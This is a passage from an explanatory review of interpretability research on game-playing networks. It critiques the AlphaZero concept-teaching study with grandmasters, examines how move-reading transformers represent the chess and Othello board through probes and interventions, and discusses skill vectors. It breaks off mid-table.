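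min_β ‖v − Σ β_i u_i^h‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γ_i u_i^a‖²

where both sums use the same number of directions, k. The first term is the squared error that remains after the best possible reconstruction of v from human games, and the second is the same for AlphaZero's games. If the errors are 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.1. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 or 18 of the original 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

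Using the same k for both sets of games is fairer than using all the available directions, since AlphaZero's games have more of them. But the score is only relative, so a vector passes even if AlphaZero's games reconstruct it poorly, as long as human games do slightly worse. The vectors also came from positions in AlphaZero's games, which may give those games an advantage even for familiar concepts. One could measure this advantage by extracting some well-known concepts in the same way and counting how many pass as novel.

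### What the four grandmasters learned

According to the Lichess article *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, the participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues don't reveal which scores belong to whom. Kramnik had already worked with DeepMind on AlphaZero, so at least one participant knew its style well.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, different from those of the others, in three phases:

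1. The grandmaster solved four puzzles for each concept and explained the choices in writing.
2. The grandmaster studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

No one told the players which puzzles shared a concept or what the concept was. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), adds that the researchers counted a correct move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong. This reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but it makes the scores depend partly on how the researchers judged the players' explanations.

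| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The journal article gives the fourth grandmaster's improvement as 6 points, which would be correct for 7 of 16. The difference hardly affects the overall result.

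The puzzles are not independent, because each player answered many of them and each concept supplied several. If they were, the 22-point gain would have a standard error of about 9 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 40. All four players improved, but this would happen one time in 16 if each player's score were equally likely to rise or fall.

In Schut and colleagues' analysis by concept, scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. The changes are whole numbers, and no set of 13 whole numbers with this split and this average has a standard error below about 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. Some improvement is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

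The cause of the improvement is harder to establish because there was no control group. All the puzzles came from a procedure that favours difficult decisions, and the players' first choices were wrong three-quarters of the time. After seeing the solutions, a grandmaster could have done better just by distrusting the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming, but reply that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas and so may be less susceptible to it. That is plausible, but the grandmaster who went from 0 to 5 correct answers had presumably been looking for non-obvious ideas in the first phase too.

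Unlike the experiment with student networks, the human study had no control group. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games and then taken the same final test. Because so few players are this strong, it would be more practical to teach each grandmaster half of the concepts and test them on the full set. If their scores rose only for the concepts they had studied, priming would be a poor explanation.

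A score of 47% also measures agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who found an equally strong alternative would have got no credit. The disagreement between training runs over the Ruy Lopez shows that AlphaZero can strongly favour one of two moves when neither is clearly better. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out lines with similar evaluations, but those evaluations also came from AlphaZero.

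### How 9.Bg5 prepares a queen sacrifice

For one concept, a grandmaster's score rose from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. In one puzzle from the first phase, the grandmaster, playing White, chose 9.Be3, which develops the bishop and supports the centre. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5 and answered 9...h6 with 10.Be3. Both lines leave the bishop on e3 with Black to move, and the only difference is that AlphaZero's line leaves Black's pawn on h6 instead of h7.

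In AlphaZero's line, Black castles kingside after 10.Be3. On move 11 the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen then takes the pawn that recaptured. Black then plays 12...Ng4, opening a diagonal for a bishop to attack the queen. White captures the knight with 13.hxg4 instead of saving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen on d4, and White's bishop on e3 recaptures. From move 11 onward, White loses a knight and the queen, worth 12 points by the usual values, and captures two knights, a bishop and a pawn, worth 10.

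Schut and colleagues say White is still better in the final position because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable. The same sacrifice would lose with the pawn on h7. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* compares the two versions and reaches a similar assessment. It also mentions a less spectacular advantage of 9.Bg5. After 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights on f3, move the other knight to h5 and advance the f-pawn with a good position. The pawn on h6 makes that advance less effective.

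Strong players know that provoking a pawn weakness can be useful, and they know about queen sacrifices. In this position, they would have to see that the first makes the second possible. The article's main objection is that a grandmaster can know the ideas involved and still reject the move because of a miscalculation. The capture 13.hxg4 is the ninth single move of the line, counting both sides. A player who considered 9.Bg5 but thought that 12...Ng4 won the queen would fail the puzzle without lacking any concept. On this view, AlphaZero's advantage is mostly in calculation.

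The objection is persuasive for this puzzle, and researchers could test it by showing grandmasters the position after 12...Ng4, once with the pawn on h6 and once with it on h7, and asking for White's best move. If the grandmasters sacrificed the queen only in the version where it works, they would understand the idea, and their difficulty at move 9 would be seeing that far ahead. The improvement from 0 to 2 correct puzzles is slight evidence that calculation was not the only problem, since studying a few solutions is unlikely to make a grandmaster calculate better. But priming could also explain the improvement, and two puzzles are very few.

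In another puzzle for the same concept, White's king is on b1 and AlphaZero plays the quiet move 21.Qd2. In one continuation, it later sacrifices a pawn with 26.b4, which opens lines near its own king. After studying the solution, the grandmaster said 21.Qd2 was useful because it protects f4 and stops a knight from reaching e4, but called the plan with b4 "not natural".

Both puzzles contain a quiet move that improves a piece and prepares an unusual sacrifice. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what else the puzzles share, or why they should form a single concept. They calculated how the concept's vector relates to the vectors of known concepts and found positive links to White's space and to recaptures. These links fit the two puzzles reasonably well, but they would also fit many other plans that gain space and involve exchanges.

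### When a grandmaster did not learn

The preprint also discusses a case in which learning failed. AlphaZero's moves in this example are 33.g4, a pawn advance on the kingside, and then 18.a4, a pawn advance on the queenside. The moves themselves give little sign of a common idea. A pawn advance can gain space, restrict an enemy piece, open a file or prevent the opponent's own advance, so a player who draws the wrong lesson from 33.g4 will not get much help with 18.a4.

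This is a weakness of teaching only by example. The student networks received the teacher's probability for every move in each training position and trained on the set many times. A grandmaster saw four examples per concept, with some continuations but no label. Schut and colleagues taught by example because any verbal explanation might have been wrong, and because chess players often train with themed puzzles. The researchers had limited time with the players and suggest that future participants could try moves against AlphaZero to see why their own ideas fail.

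Failure to improve does not show that a concept is beyond human understanding. With only four puzzles before and four after, one unusually difficult position could hide what a player has learned, and a gain of one puzzle is poor evidence that the player has understood the concept. The researchers mention overthinking as another possible reason for a player's failure to improve.

### Known ideas with different priorities

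Whether AlphaZero's concepts are new depends partly on what we compare them with. The novelty score compares them with human games, but it uses AlphaZero's network to represent both. If people distinguish two kinds of position that the network treats alike, the "human" directions won't include that distinction. Human games are also an incomplete record of what people know. A grandmaster may know a plan well but rarely get to use it because good opponents prevent it, so a concept can be rare in the activations from human games without being unknown to people.

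Schut and colleagues recognise that any complex new concept will probably be related to known ones, such as sacrifices or long-term weaknesses, but argue that it can still be new when it applies to particular arrangements of pieces. They add that any description in ordinary language will make a concept resemble existing ones, because the words already have meanings. Both points are reasonable, but together they make novelty hard to disprove, because critics can't use a familiar description as evidence that people already had the concept.

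Defining a concept as a function of the position does not help much here, because anyone can create a new concept by joining two old ones. For example, "White can sacrifice the queen for two minor pieces and Black has a pawn on h6" is a different function from either of its parts. Such a combination is interesting when it changes the correct decision and experts did not use it. The puzzle scores are more direct evidence of this than the novelty score, but they can't show whether a player lacked the concept or just missed a variation.

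AlphaZero's priorities seem to differ from human players' even when the ideas are familiar. In one position, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's king on f8. Most players would continue with Rxh5, according to Schut and colleagues. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1 and begins to regroup on the queenside. This reduces the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it was the only plan AlphaZero found that keeps White's advantage. Moving pieces to the queenside is a familiar idea, but it is unusual to do so when an attack on the king looks so promising.

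The researchers think that people learn to associate certain positions with certain concepts and then consider too few other concepts. They suggest that AlphaZero gives less importance to material and switches more easily between the two sides of the board. They add that people play to beat a particular opponent, who may be short of time or energy, while AlphaZero trains to play as well as possible. If they are right, much of what grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero is when to apply ideas they already have. That may be quite valuable, but it is a more modest finding than a body of chess concepts unknown to humans.

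A simpler test of novelty is whether people had played an idea before a machine did. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses the word in roughly this sense when it credits game-playing systems with ideas that "no human had produced" and that changed how experts play. Researchers can check such claims against records of earlier games without measuring anything inside a network. In chess, Press and Golubev mention AlphaZero's habit of advancing its h-pawn to h6 to restrict a castled king, an idea players can easily describe and copy. An idea may therefore be new to expert play without corresponding to a new direction in the activations. A direction that scores as novel may also correspond to something players have known for years.

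### Later work on contrasting good and bad lines

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) builds on the idea of finding concepts in sequences of positions. It trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from optimal and suboptimal lines, encouraging features that differ between them, instead of solving a separate problem for each vector. This method makes it easier to examine many candidate concepts at once and allows several features to explain one plan. The features include strategic concepts, which the paper sorts into a taxonomy, but the method alone does not show whether strong players already know them. Lomasov and colleagues raise a different limitation of the work by Schut and colleagues, whose concepts came only from standard chess positions.

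Press and Golubev also compare good continuations with bad ones, but try to describe the difference in words. They use language models to generate rules as short programs, such as "the player to move is ahead in material", and keep the rules that are true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain a move, their method selects the rules that best separate the continuations after that move from those after a weaker alternative. They use Stockfish as the engine and don't claim that the rules match its internal reasoning.

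Their test includes the kind of near miss that showed that the rule about the pawn on d6 was flawed. For each move, they check the rules on unseen positions that keep the advantage, positions that never had it, and positions where the player had it and then lost it. A rule's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups. Models that proposed rules from the given position alone averaged at most 17.3%. Rules selected by the new method averaged 29.6% at best. Even with Stockfish's continuations available, it is still hard to find a short description of why one move is better.

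Some of the accepted rules also have no common name. One applies when the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent than for the player. A chess player can understand this rule immediately, so the lack of a name is poor evidence that an idea is hard for people to understand. AlphaZero's concepts may be hard to name partly because people have put little effort into describing them.

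Press and Golubev then had 15 titled players compare explanations from the new method with explanations from direct prompting, without telling them which was which. The players preferred the new method in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% interval from 48.5% to 70.9%. The study measured whether players found an explanation convincing and did not test whether they learned from it, but it had the comparison condition that the grandmaster experiment lacked. Even with more than twice as many responses as the four grandmasters gave across their two tests, the interval includes 50%.

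## How does a transformer that reads only moves represent the board?

Toshniwal and colleagues tested how well a transformer tracks the board by giving it the start of a game and a starting square for the next move, then checking whether the destination it predicted was legal. The results depend strongly on the amount of training data.

### Legal destinations after 51 to 100 moves

The 1,000 test positions came after 51 to 100 moves, counting both players' moves, and none of the game records leading to them appeared in the training data. The researchers left out pawns because they have so few possible moves. They trained the same 12-layer network on three amounts of data and scored the destination it rated most probable.

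| Training games | Legal destination for the piece the player moved | Legal destination for another movable piece | The destination the player chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 26.7% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 42.2% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 52.0% |

The network named an illegal destination about a quarter of the time when trained on 15,000 games, but rarely when trained on 200,000. Making the network larger did not make up for a lack of data. A 24-layer version scored only 67.8% with 15,000 games, though it slightly beat the smaller network with 200,000. The last column also depends on chess skill. The networks did better than a random choice among the legal destinations, which would match the player's choice 19.6% of the time, so they had learned something about which moves people prefer.

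Scores are lower for pieces that the player didn't move. Toshniwal and colleagues explain that such a piece has legal moves but often no sensible ones, and the network learned only from moves that someone had a reason to play. The network may therefore predict an illegal move because the piece has no sensible one, as well as because it has the wrong location for the piece.

Adding the moving piece's letter to some of the training moves made it possible to test tracking separately from move choice. A prompt could then end with "N" to test whether the network named a square with a knight on it. After training on 200,000 games, the network always found a piece of the right type when the prompt gave the type the player was about to move, and did so 99.6% of the time when it gave another type. After training on 15,000 games, the rates were 91.3% and 89.3%, respectively.

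With 15,000 training games, the letters also raised the share of legal destinations on the original task from 74.0% to 88.4%. With 200,000 games, they made almost no difference. The network trained on fewer games apparently struggled largely because it didn't know which piece stood where, which it could learn from moves alone when given more games. However, the networks that scored almost perfectly on the letter prompts had received some help, because each letter reveals part of the board.

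Toshniwal and colleagues also limited how much earlier text the network could use. A player needs only the current position to find the legal moves, apart from a few special rules, but a transformer stores no position and has to work from the text at every step. When each layer could use only the latest 50 tokens, or about 25 moves, the score with 50,000 games fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. An LSTM, an older kind of network that keeps a running summary instead of looking back at the text, scored 73.8%.

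These tests show that the network's predictions depend on the position, but they don't show how its activations represent it. Researchers first studied that question in detail with a different game.

### Othello and the labels "mine" and "yours"

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc flips every line of opposing discs enclosed between it and another disc of the player's colour. A transcript lists only the squares where the players placed discs, so a reader has to work out the colours.

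*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to continue transcripts of Othello games with legal moves. Later researchers mostly studied the version trained on random legal games, which reflect no human or machine strategy. Linear probes did poorly at reading the board from this version's activations, but a small non-linear network could identify each square's content with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained Othello-GPT, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025).

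Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had failed because they had to label each square black, white or empty. When they changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player to move, a linear probe got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with at most 75.0% with the old labels.

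The relabelling matters because of simple algebra. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m·t = +1. Suppose the activations contain m and t, and a probe computes

g = w₁m + w₂t + b

and answers "black" when g is positive. It has to be positive for (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and adding those two cases gives 2b > 0. It has to be negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and adding those gives 2b < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both, although a non-linear probe can easily compute the product. A linear probe can therefore miss information that is plainly present if the researcher asks for it in the wrong terms.

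The old linear probes reached 75% accuracy, which is about what a probe would get by separating empty squares from occupied ones and then guessing the colour, since nearly half the squares are empty on average over a game. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that researchers should compare every probe score with what simple parts of the input predict on their own. He revisited four well-known probing studies in this way, including one on Othello. Some of their claims held up, but the input text largely explained others.

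Nanda and colleagues then changed the network's internal board by adding the probe's directions to the activations. In each of 1,000 test cases, they flipped a disc on the internal board, left the transcript unchanged, and compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board. This intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

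They also traced part of the computation. Once someone plays on a square in Othello, it stays occupied, so the model can find the empty squares just from which squares appear in the text. A probe separated empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy immediately after the first layer's attention step. The model works out the discs' colours in later layers, because each new disc can flip several others. Some attention heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is and others only to the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "yours" encoding.

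Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it cannot be replaying the game one move per layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works even on a one-layer version. The network must compute most of the board from the whole transcript in a few parallel steps, whereas a person following the game with a set of discs would update the board move by move.

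*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT (2025)* summarises the usual account as a two-step procedure, in which the network updates its internal board and then derives the legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the correct set of legal moves often appears in an earlier layer than the correct board. Few squares are empty by then and most of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to use a shortcut. Changing the internal board still changed the predicted moves in these endgames, which suggests that the network uses both the board and a shortcut.

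### How Karvonen's networks compare with untrained ones

The Othello experiments didn't settle whether a network learns the board as well from real games as from random ones. The earlier researchers had also trained a model on 132,921 Othello games between people, but the linear methods worked poorly on it. Karvonen suspected that the collection was too small and used about 120 times as many games, the 16 million from Lichess. His success supports that explanation but doesn't confirm it, because he also switched from Othello to chess.

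He fitted his probes to 10,000 games that the networks had not trained on and tested them on another 10,000. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller one, compared with 74.7% and 75.0% in untrained networks of the same sizes.

An untrained network scores so high partly because "empty" is often the right guess. Half the squares are empty at the start of a game, and every capture leaves one more empty. Many occupied squares are also predictable, because each square has its own probe. The probe for g1, for example, can learn that White's king often stands there after castling.

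The scores for each piece support this explanation. Karvonen reports them as F1. For knights, F1 combines the share of the probe's "knight" answers that are right with the share of actual knights it finds, and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Content of the square | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.997 | 0.818 |
| Own rook | 0.995 | 0.646 |
| Own king | 0.997 | 0.644 |
| Own pawn | 0.994 | 0.631 |
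| Own queen | 0.998 | 0.570 |
| Own knight | 0.997 | 0.499 |
| Own bishop | 0.998 | 0.475 |

With the untrained network, the probe does best on empty squares, followed by rooks, kings and pawns, which often stay on their starting squares or move to a few standard ones. It does worst on knights and bishops, which usually leave their starting squares early and can go to many others. These differences almost disappear with the trained network.

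The untrained network probably also preserves some information about the text. Its random layers still produce different activations for different characters and for early and late points in a game, and a probe can use these differences. Karvonen doesn't report the accuracy of always guessing a square's most common content at a given move number. For Othello, Nanda and colleagues found that this kind of guess was right for 61.8% of squares. A probe on their untrained network was right for at most 37%, so an untrained network isn't always the hardest baseline to beat.

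In chess, a probe with 74.7% accuracy misclassifies about 16 of the 64 squares in an average position, while one with 99.6% accuracy misclassifies about 0.26, or roughly one square in every four positions. The more accurate probe must therefore get at least 74% of positions completely right, because its errors would affect only 26% of positions even if each fell in a different one. The actual share of fully correct positions is probably higher, since one misplaced piece usually makes two squares wrong.

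Probe accuracy peaks at layer 6 of the smaller network but reaches a similar level only at layer 12 of the larger one. Karvonen had expected a network to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. But training rewards only the final prediction, so computing the board early gives the larger network no advantage, and it may work out candidate moves at the same time as the board.

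Karvonen adopted the labels "mine" and "yours" from the work on Othello, but his results can't show whether his networks encode the board that way. He fitted one set of probes to positions at White's moves and another to positions at Black's. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the probes would work equally well if the networks encoded black and white. Fitting probes to positions from both players' turns together, once with each kind of label, would show which encoding the networks use.

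### Deleting a piece from the internal board

To test whether the networks use this board, Karvonen edited the activations in 5,000 positions. In each one, he chose a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted that piece's direction. Then he sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on the real board and on a board without the piece.

| Network | Piece deleted internally? | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
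|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | No | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 50 million parameters | Yes | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 25 million parameters | No | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 25 million parameters | Yes | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without the intervention, only 40.5% of the larger network's moves are legal once the piece is gone. The experiment's design makes this baseline low, mainly because the network still outputs moves for the missing piece.

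The results on the real board suggest that subtracting the direction changes the model's internal board, rather than just making moves by that pawn less likely. Discouraging pawn moves could also explain the rise to 92.0% after the intervention, but the remaining moves should then still be legal on the real board. Instead, the share of legal moves there falls from 99.9% to 85.4%. Some of the new moves go to squares that are occupied in the real game. In Karvonen's example, a queen on d3 can move to c2 once the pawn is gone.

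The share of legal moves is 6.6 percentage points higher on the altered board than on the real one, so at least 6.6% of the sampled moves are legal only if the piece is missing. For the smaller network, the figure is at least 8.6%. The intervention evidently makes the network treat the square as empty in at least some positions, which is stronger evidence for an internal board than the rise to 92.0%.

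The intervention also makes other pawns fainter on the internal board, and about 8% of the larger network's moves are illegal even on the altered board. Some interference may be unavoidable, because the probes have 64 × 13 = 832 directions while the activations at each layer have only 512 dimensions. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so subtracting one also shifts the readings for others. When Karvonen searched for the best intervention strength separately in each position, about 98% of the moves were legal on the altered board. That is an upper limit, because the search used the outcome to choose the strength.

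Where in the network Karvonen intervenes matters a great deal. He also changed the smaller network at only one layer at a time:

| Layer changed | Legal moves on the altered board |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 7.7% |
| Layer 2 | 23.0% |
| Layer 3 | 47.6% |
| Layer 4 | 73.4% |
| Layer 5 | 85.5% |
| Layer 6 | 77.2% |
| Layer 7 | 56.8% |
| Layer 8 | 42.5% |

Intervening at layer 8 gives about the same result as no intervention (41.0%), presumably because the move is largely determined by then. At the first two layers, the result is worse than with no intervention, so a large change there seems to damage the computation. The internal board influences the move mainly through the middle layers.

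This pattern may partly explain why Balogh and Jelasity (2026) reached a conflicting result. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, they trained 24 chess transformers on move text and concluded that the boards they extracted have no causal role in most of the models. Their probes read the last layer, where Karvonen's intervention also had almost no effect. A board representation can affect a network's output from the middle layers without doing so from the last, although the difference in layers may not explain the whole disagreement.

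### Reconstructing the whole position exactly

Karvonen reports probe accuracy as an average per square, but a single wrong square can make a legal move appear illegal. More recent tests therefore require the complete position. Walker and Lyons mention two from 2025 that give language models a list of moves. Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark checks for the exact final board, while Harang and colleagues compare the legal continuations of the predicted board with those of the real one. The second method does not penalize an error that leaves the legal continuations unchanged.

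In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks directly on this task with 10 million Lichess games. Each move is one token that specifies the starting square, the destination and any promotion. After every move, the network must give 75 labels: 64 describe the squares, and the other 11 cover the side to move, castling rights, en passant and two move counters. A position counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right.

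The starting and destination squares of the moves are almost enough to tell which squares are empty. A square is empty if the latest move to mention it started there, and occupied if that move ended there. Identifying the piece on an occupied square takes more steps. After "g1f3" and later "f3e5", a network has to trace e5 back to f3 and f3 back to g1 to work out that a knight is on e5. It also has to learn exceptions such as castling, which moves a rook that the notation doesn't mention, and en passant, which removes a pawn from a square that the move doesn't name.

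Karvonen's networks have a different problem because they read standard notation, in which "Ne5" gives the knight's destination but not the square it left.

On games between people that were not in the training data, Walker and Lyons' transformers improved quickly with size:

| Parameters | Layers | Single labels correct | Complete positions correct | Games with every position correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
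| 3.1 million | 1 | 95.83% | 26.69% | 0.02% |
| 7.8 million | 2 | 99.45% | 74.44% | 11.91% |
| 18.1 million | 4 | 100.00% | 99.86% | 97.35% |
| 36.7 million | 6 | 100.00% | 99.96% | 99.61% |

The network in the second row gets 99.45% of the labels right, but it gets about a quarter of the complete positions wrong and follows fewer than one game in eight without an error. The larger networks have both more layers and wider ones, so these results don't separate the effect of depth from that of width.

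Walker and Lyons also tested three kinds of recurrent network, which update a running state after each move instead of looking back at the whole record. With about 8 million parameters, these got between 96.6% and 99.1% of complete positions right, far more than the transformer. With about 18 million, the transformer and all three recurrent networks got between 99.85% and 99.94% right. Toshniwal and colleagues had instead found that the transformer did better than the LSTM, but they used an older recurrent design, much less data and a different training objective.

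Memorised positions cannot explain the high scores. About 17% of the test move sequences, each running from the start of a game to a given move, also appeared in training, as did about 23% of the test positions if the counters are ignored. The largest transformer still got 99.95% of the positions that did not appear in training completely right. Common patterns in human play may still have helped, and scores are lower on random games.

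Walker and Lyons' networks received the correct position after every move in training, while Karvonen's received only text. The benchmark shows that a fairly small transformer can compute the exact position from moves, but it can't show that training a network to predict the next move leads it to do so. The evidence for that comes from Karvonen's probes and interventions. His larger network has more parameters than any of Walker and Lyons' transformers, but its board is less accurate. This isn't surprising, since it also had to learn which moves people play, and a slightly wrong board often doesn't make its predictions worse.

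### What an engine has at the first layer

A network that receives the board as input, such as AlphaZero or *Chessformer*, does not have to work out the position from the moves. Its input even shows the board from the perspective of the player to move, while Othello-GPT learned to represent the board that way without being designed to.

AlphaZero's convolutions also build in which squares are neighbours. Karvonen's networks start with "e4" and "e5" as just pairs of characters, and can learn how the squares relate only from the moves in millions of games. Karvonen's probes covered only the contents of the squares, so it is unknown how his networks represent castling rights. An engine also receives these rights as input, but Walker and Lyons showed that a transformer can work them out.

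A transformer trained on transcripts thus recovers much of the structure that an engine receives as input. In Karvonen's larger network, the board becomes fully readable only at layer 12 of 16, whereas AlphaZero can use it from the first layer. This makes it risky to compare the depth at which a concept appears in the two kinds of network.

Recovering the board from move text alone is impressive, but it is little evidence that the network shares human ideas about chess. The moves and the rules are enough to determine where the pieces are, and Othello-GPT learned to represent its board from randomly generated games rather than human ones.

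## What do models of human games represent beyond the board?

A person's move depends on the position, but also on what they notice, what they overlook and how strong they are. A network that predicts human moves can therefore be more accurate if it estimates who is playing.

Suppose that in some position 60% of weak players make a certain blunder but only 10% of strong players do, and that the two groups are equally common. A network that can't distinguish the groups should give the blunder a probability of 35%, which leaves 0.93 bits of uncertainty about whether it will happen. If the network can distinguish them, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits for weak players and 0.47 for strong ones, or 0.72 on average. Distinguishing the groups therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.21 bits, and training to predict the next symbol rewards any such reduction.

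Knowing players' strength helps predict their chess moves, but only modestly. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of Maia, a model that imitates human play with a separate network for each rating group. The version for players rated 1100 predicted 51.5% of the moves of players below 1600, but only 45.9% of the moves of players above 2000. The 1900 version predicted 48.5% and 53.2%, respectively. Choosing the best of the three versions for each group of players gives an average of 52.4%, while the 1500 version alone averages 51.4%. The gain is about one percentage point, although this measure counts only the top-ranked move and ignores better probabilities for the others.

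### Reading a player's rating from the moves

Karvonen tested whether his two networks estimate the players' strength. He fitted linear probes to activations from turns 25 to 35, because the first few moves reveal little about a player. He first trained a probe to predict White's exact rating. Its average error was 150 Elo points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The gap is small because most players in his data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, which limits the error of even a poor probe.

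He then gave the probe an easier task: separating players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The best probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 88.6% on the smaller one, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% on untrained networks of the same sizes. Training the larger network therefore eliminated about two-thirds of the errors. But the task leaves out players rated between the two groups, who make up most of the data. The two groups also differ greatly in strength, since the Elo formula gives a player rated 2050 an expected score of about 95% against one rated 1550.

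The probe could be using evidence such as blunders, the choice of opening or the state of the game after 25 turns. It may also use the opponent's moves. Most online games are between players of similar strength, as Tang and colleagues note, so a blunder by Black is evidence that White is weak too. The score shows that the activations contain information about skill, but not that the network attributes it to one player.

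Probes read the players' skill most accurately at the last layer and the board most accurately at an earlier one. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and some possible moves in parallel with the players' skill, then uses its skill estimate near the end to choose among the moves. However, skill probes also become more accurate with depth in untrained networks, which he finds peculiar, so their peak at the last layer is weak evidence for his explanation.

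### What happens when the network expects stronger players

If the network uses its estimate of skill, changing the estimate should change how well it plays. Karvonen computed a skill vector by averaging the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this vector to the activations at every character of the game should make the network continue as if strong players were playing, and subtracting it should do the opposite. He limited the strength of the change so that at least 98% of the moves remained legal. Each network then played 5,000 games against the weakest setting of Stockfish in each condition, from the normal starting position and from positions after 20 random moves. A draw counts as half a win.

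| Network and starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Subtracting the vector makes the networks play much worse, but this alone proves little, because many kinds of damage would do the same. Adding it improves their play, which is stronger evidence because it is much less likely to happen by accident. From the normal starting position the improvement is small, and Karvonen reports the best of several settings, which may exaggerate it slightly. He suggests that the networks may already have been playing about as well as they could, because the players in their training games had an average rating of 1690, which is above the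 networks' own ability.

The larger network's win rate after random moves rises 2.6-fold, from 16.7% to 43.2%. The initial rate is probably low because random moves resemble those of very weak players, so the network predicts that weak play will continue. The skill probe supports this explanation, as it classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random beginnings as low-skill. A low win rate in these games therefore reflects the network's prediction of weak play as well as its ability.

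The vector recovers about half of the drop in win rate from 69.6% to 16.7% after random moves. Some of the rest may be unrecoverable, because random moves can leave a player in a lost position. "Skill" may also not be the best name for what the vector changes. Games between strong players differ from games between weak ones in many ways, and a vector for "an orderly game" might have the same effect. A second vector, taken from the probe's weights, raised the larger network's win rate after random moves to 42.2%, close to the first vector's result. This similarity is some evidence that what the probe reads also influences the choice of move.

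### Why a self-play engine has little use for a model of weak players

In self-play, the same network plays both sides, so it can't use a difference in strength to forecast the result. The policy's training target also doesn't depend on who is playing. If White has just lost a knight for nothing, a transformer trained on game transcripts should predict more mistakes from White. AlphaZero's policy is trained to match the result of its search from the new position, which would be the same if White had given up the knight on purpose.

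Self-play games contain some bad moves because the program samples its early moves in proportion to the search's visit counts. These bad moves result from chance, so they don't predict that the same player will blunder again. Differences in strength could matter slightly for a network trained on a fixed collection of older games. If the collection covers a long stretch of a self-play run, the early games come from weaker networks, and recognising them might help the network predict their results.

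This argument is based on the training objective. The studies of AlphaZero and Leela described so far did not look for player skill, so they provide no direct evidence that it is absent. The results of a probe for skill would also be easy to misread. AlphaZero's input includes the seven previous positions, and a probe might detect recent blunders from those even if the network made no use of them. A researcher would need to fit the same probe to the raw input for comparison.

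### Forks and pins in a network that reads only moves

Besides skill, a model of human games might represent the tactics and plans behind the moves. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested for some tactical concepts, although their main aim was to measure how well sparse autoencoders work. Chess suits that purpose because a program can check exactly whether a feature matches "a knight on f3" or "a pinned piece". They trained more than 500 autoencoders on the activations after layer 6 of an eight-layer chess transformer from Karvonen's earlier work.

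One set of test properties covered piece positions. A second set, which drew on the AlphaZero study, included forks, pins, the bishop pair and a possible capture of the queen. For each property, the researchers fitted a linear probe, looked for the single autoencoder feature that matched it best, and scored both by F1. The table gives the best result from any of their autoencoders, with the result for an untrained network in brackets.

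| Property | Linear probe | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|
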